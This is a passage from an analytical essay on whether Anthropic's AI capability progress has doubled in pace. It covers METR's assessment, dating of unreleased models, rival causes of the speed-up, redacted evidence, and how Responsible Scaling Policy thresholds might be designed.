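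There is therefore fairly strong evidence of some acceleration, but not of a doubling. METR's main estimate would have set off an alarm with a threshold of 1.5 but not one with a threshold of 2, just as in 2024.

### How unreleased models changed the picture

The unreleased models continue to pull away from the old trend, which is inconsistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Outsiders could still argue for a single jump in November 2026, since the public models alone are consistent with a step at Mythos followed by the old pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

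In April, scores from well after the disputed jump were missing. The unreleased models supplied these scores, which a nowcast based on public data couldn't have replaced. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Adding unreleased models requires a consistent way of dating them. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst dated released models by their public launch but the newest, unreleased ones by internal availability, two months before they would normally launch. A year of steady progress would then appear to have taken ten months, and the pace would seem to have risen by 20% when it hadn't changed. The analyst could avoid this by using internal dates for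 every model, or by estimating when the unreleased ones would normally have come out.

The extra scores are also less independent than they look. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, their scores reduce the measurement error but are little evidence of whether the next generation will stay on the trend.

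dprkay, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart, found that the data also fit a combination of the two explanations. In that version, Mythos Preview brought a substantial jump, and progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for its effects on research to appear, the ratio is 1.69. METR's data therefore count against a jump alone, but not against a jump plus a smaller acceleration. The Opus models on their own have lately risen by about 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models' 27 to 29. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is using Mythos models to help train the smaller ones, which would let them catch up for a while. A slope from either family alone could therefore mislead.

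The delay roughly matched the earlier slope calculation, which suggested that an analyst would probably detect a doubling from 14 points a year within six months. Anthropic published its first estimates about six months after the apparent break, although it couldn't yet rule out a jump. METR's much better evidence came out after thirteen months.

### From detection to cause

A steeper slope doesn't show why it steepened. METR considered three main possible causes: more computing power, other changes such as hiring, and help from AI.

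#### Computing power

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025. That steady growth could account for much of the progress in both periods, but it would add the same number of points a year to each, so it couldn't explain the acceleration.

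dprkay suggests that METR's conclusion may apply only to the change in slope. Mythos Preview could have had more training compute than the Opus models released around it, even if the company's compute grew steadily over the long run. That would produce a jump, and something else would have made the later trend steeper.

#### People, methods and AI

Anthropic's explanation for its acceleration has changed over the year. In April it interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was still fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. But the company also called its models a key factor in keeping the faster pace going.

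METR reached a similar conclusion. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

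Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. Let c be the progress that comes from growth in computing power and m the progress that comes from better methods. The old pace is m + c. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires m to rise to 2m + c, which is

2 + c/m

times its old value. If the two sources used to contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast. If computing power contributed half as much as methods, the figure is 2.5.

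Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for the speed-up in methods, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra guesses that about ten times as much labour is now required.

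In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. There is reason to discount the match with Cotra's tenfold. Anthropic's earlier survey, for Mythos Preview, averaged about 4, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up of all staff work very unlikely. In April, Anthropic had also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the one reported. If the pace rises as a fixed power of labour, that estimate implies that a 12-fold speed-up makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. The same poll can therefore support a doubling of the pace or a much smaller effect, depending on the model of research. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

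#### A late arrival of reasoning training

The strongest rival explanation is that Anthropic accelerated because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI had done earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page of short posts begun in 2024, argues that the industry's 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend accelerated only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, on both the public ECI and the AECI. Few people credit AI research assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and Anthropic's may not have depended on them either.

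This explanation fits the lower ratio of 1.4 that METR finds when it includes other developers, and METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. But it explains the start of the acceleration better than its continuation. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If the boost from raising that share is fading, something else must be sustaining the pace, and AI assistance is a plausible candidate. This argument is far from conclusive, because the public frontier has kept rising at its faster pace since 2024 without an obvious second cause.

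Future scores could help distinguish between the explanations. If the cause is a delayed boost from reasoning training, Anthropic's scores should settle onto a new straight line or the pace should fall back. If AI improves research, and better research improves AI enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the line should keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects this is already happening, with a pace about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and about double more recently, but there are too few scores to confirm it.

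#### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR, the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". They covered most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration was a factor other than AI, but the factor itself is redacted.

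Outsiders can therefore check much of the evidence for an acceleration but little of the evidence about its cause. The 80% estimate depends on METR's judgement, and METR, which saw the private data, still found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

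Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for summary figures, such as AI's estimated share of the speed-up at each stage of training, which might reveal little about how to reproduce the speed-up.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

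Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration in advance in its voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic doesn't think it is close to. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of progress, which Zinner explains as two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year.

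The doubling refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, as Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 after readers pointed out the ambiguity. Staff who report working 12 times as fast may be producing better models only twice as fast, or less. Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, whereas the current policy compares the pace with both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would now expect without that help.

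Those two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled it. METR's central figures are therefore close to the threshold on the first comparison but well short of it on the second.

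Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must be likely to bring even greater acceleration. METR's estimate of 80% would satisfy the first of these conditions. On the second, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

#### Just below two

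In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy (Benzinga, 2026). The private version was more equivocal. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

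METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate that the factor was 1.97. The old pace was 15.5 points a year, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, far smaller than any analyst could measure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. By November, Cotra read METR's new assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

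Anthropic's stock-market filings show how its position changed in about two weeks. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

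### What to do when an estimate straddles the line

If we treat METR's main interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2. The earlier formula for choosing a threshold then implies that a particular response is worthwhile if omitting it during a real doubling would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as making it unnecessarily.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, explains that crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. Anthropic doesn't have to stop training models. According to Zinner, these goals include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. They also include ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether Anthropic's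 models behave as intended, and better internal testing of its safeguards. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

Most of these measures would be useful even if the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.6, and keeping better records also makes the next estimate more reliable. A 40% chance should therefore be more than enough to start them. Pausing development would require much stronger evidence. A single threshold of 2 can't reflect this difference in how much evidence each action needs. It also leads to arguments about whether the best estimate is 1.97 or 2.03, which shouldn't affect anyone's decision.

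A rule with two thresholds, like the one suggested earlier, would work better. A company could begin the less demanding measures when the chance of a doubled pace passes 20%, and require an explicit decision about continuing development at 50%, though these percentages are only illustrative. The company should publish each estimate with its interval and say how it changes with the choice of models and baseline.

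The rule also needs a condition for ending the precautions. In the 2024 data, the ratio rose above 2 and later fell just below it as new models arrived. A company that dropped its precautions whenever the ratio fell below 2 could do so during a real acceleration. It would be safer to keep them until the chance of a doubled pace had stayed below perhaps 10% for two or three assessments in a row.

Allowing expectations to trigger the alarm reduces the delay, which matters because Anthropic describes much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark trend steepens, the research behind the new models is already finished. But an alarm based on forecasts is only as reliable as the forecasts, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to be. Anthropic could give METR dated forecasts of AECI scores before training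 each major model, and let METR publish their accuracy after the model's release. After several models, outsiders would have some measure of how often the alarm is wrong, without seeing the methods Anthropic wants to keep secret.
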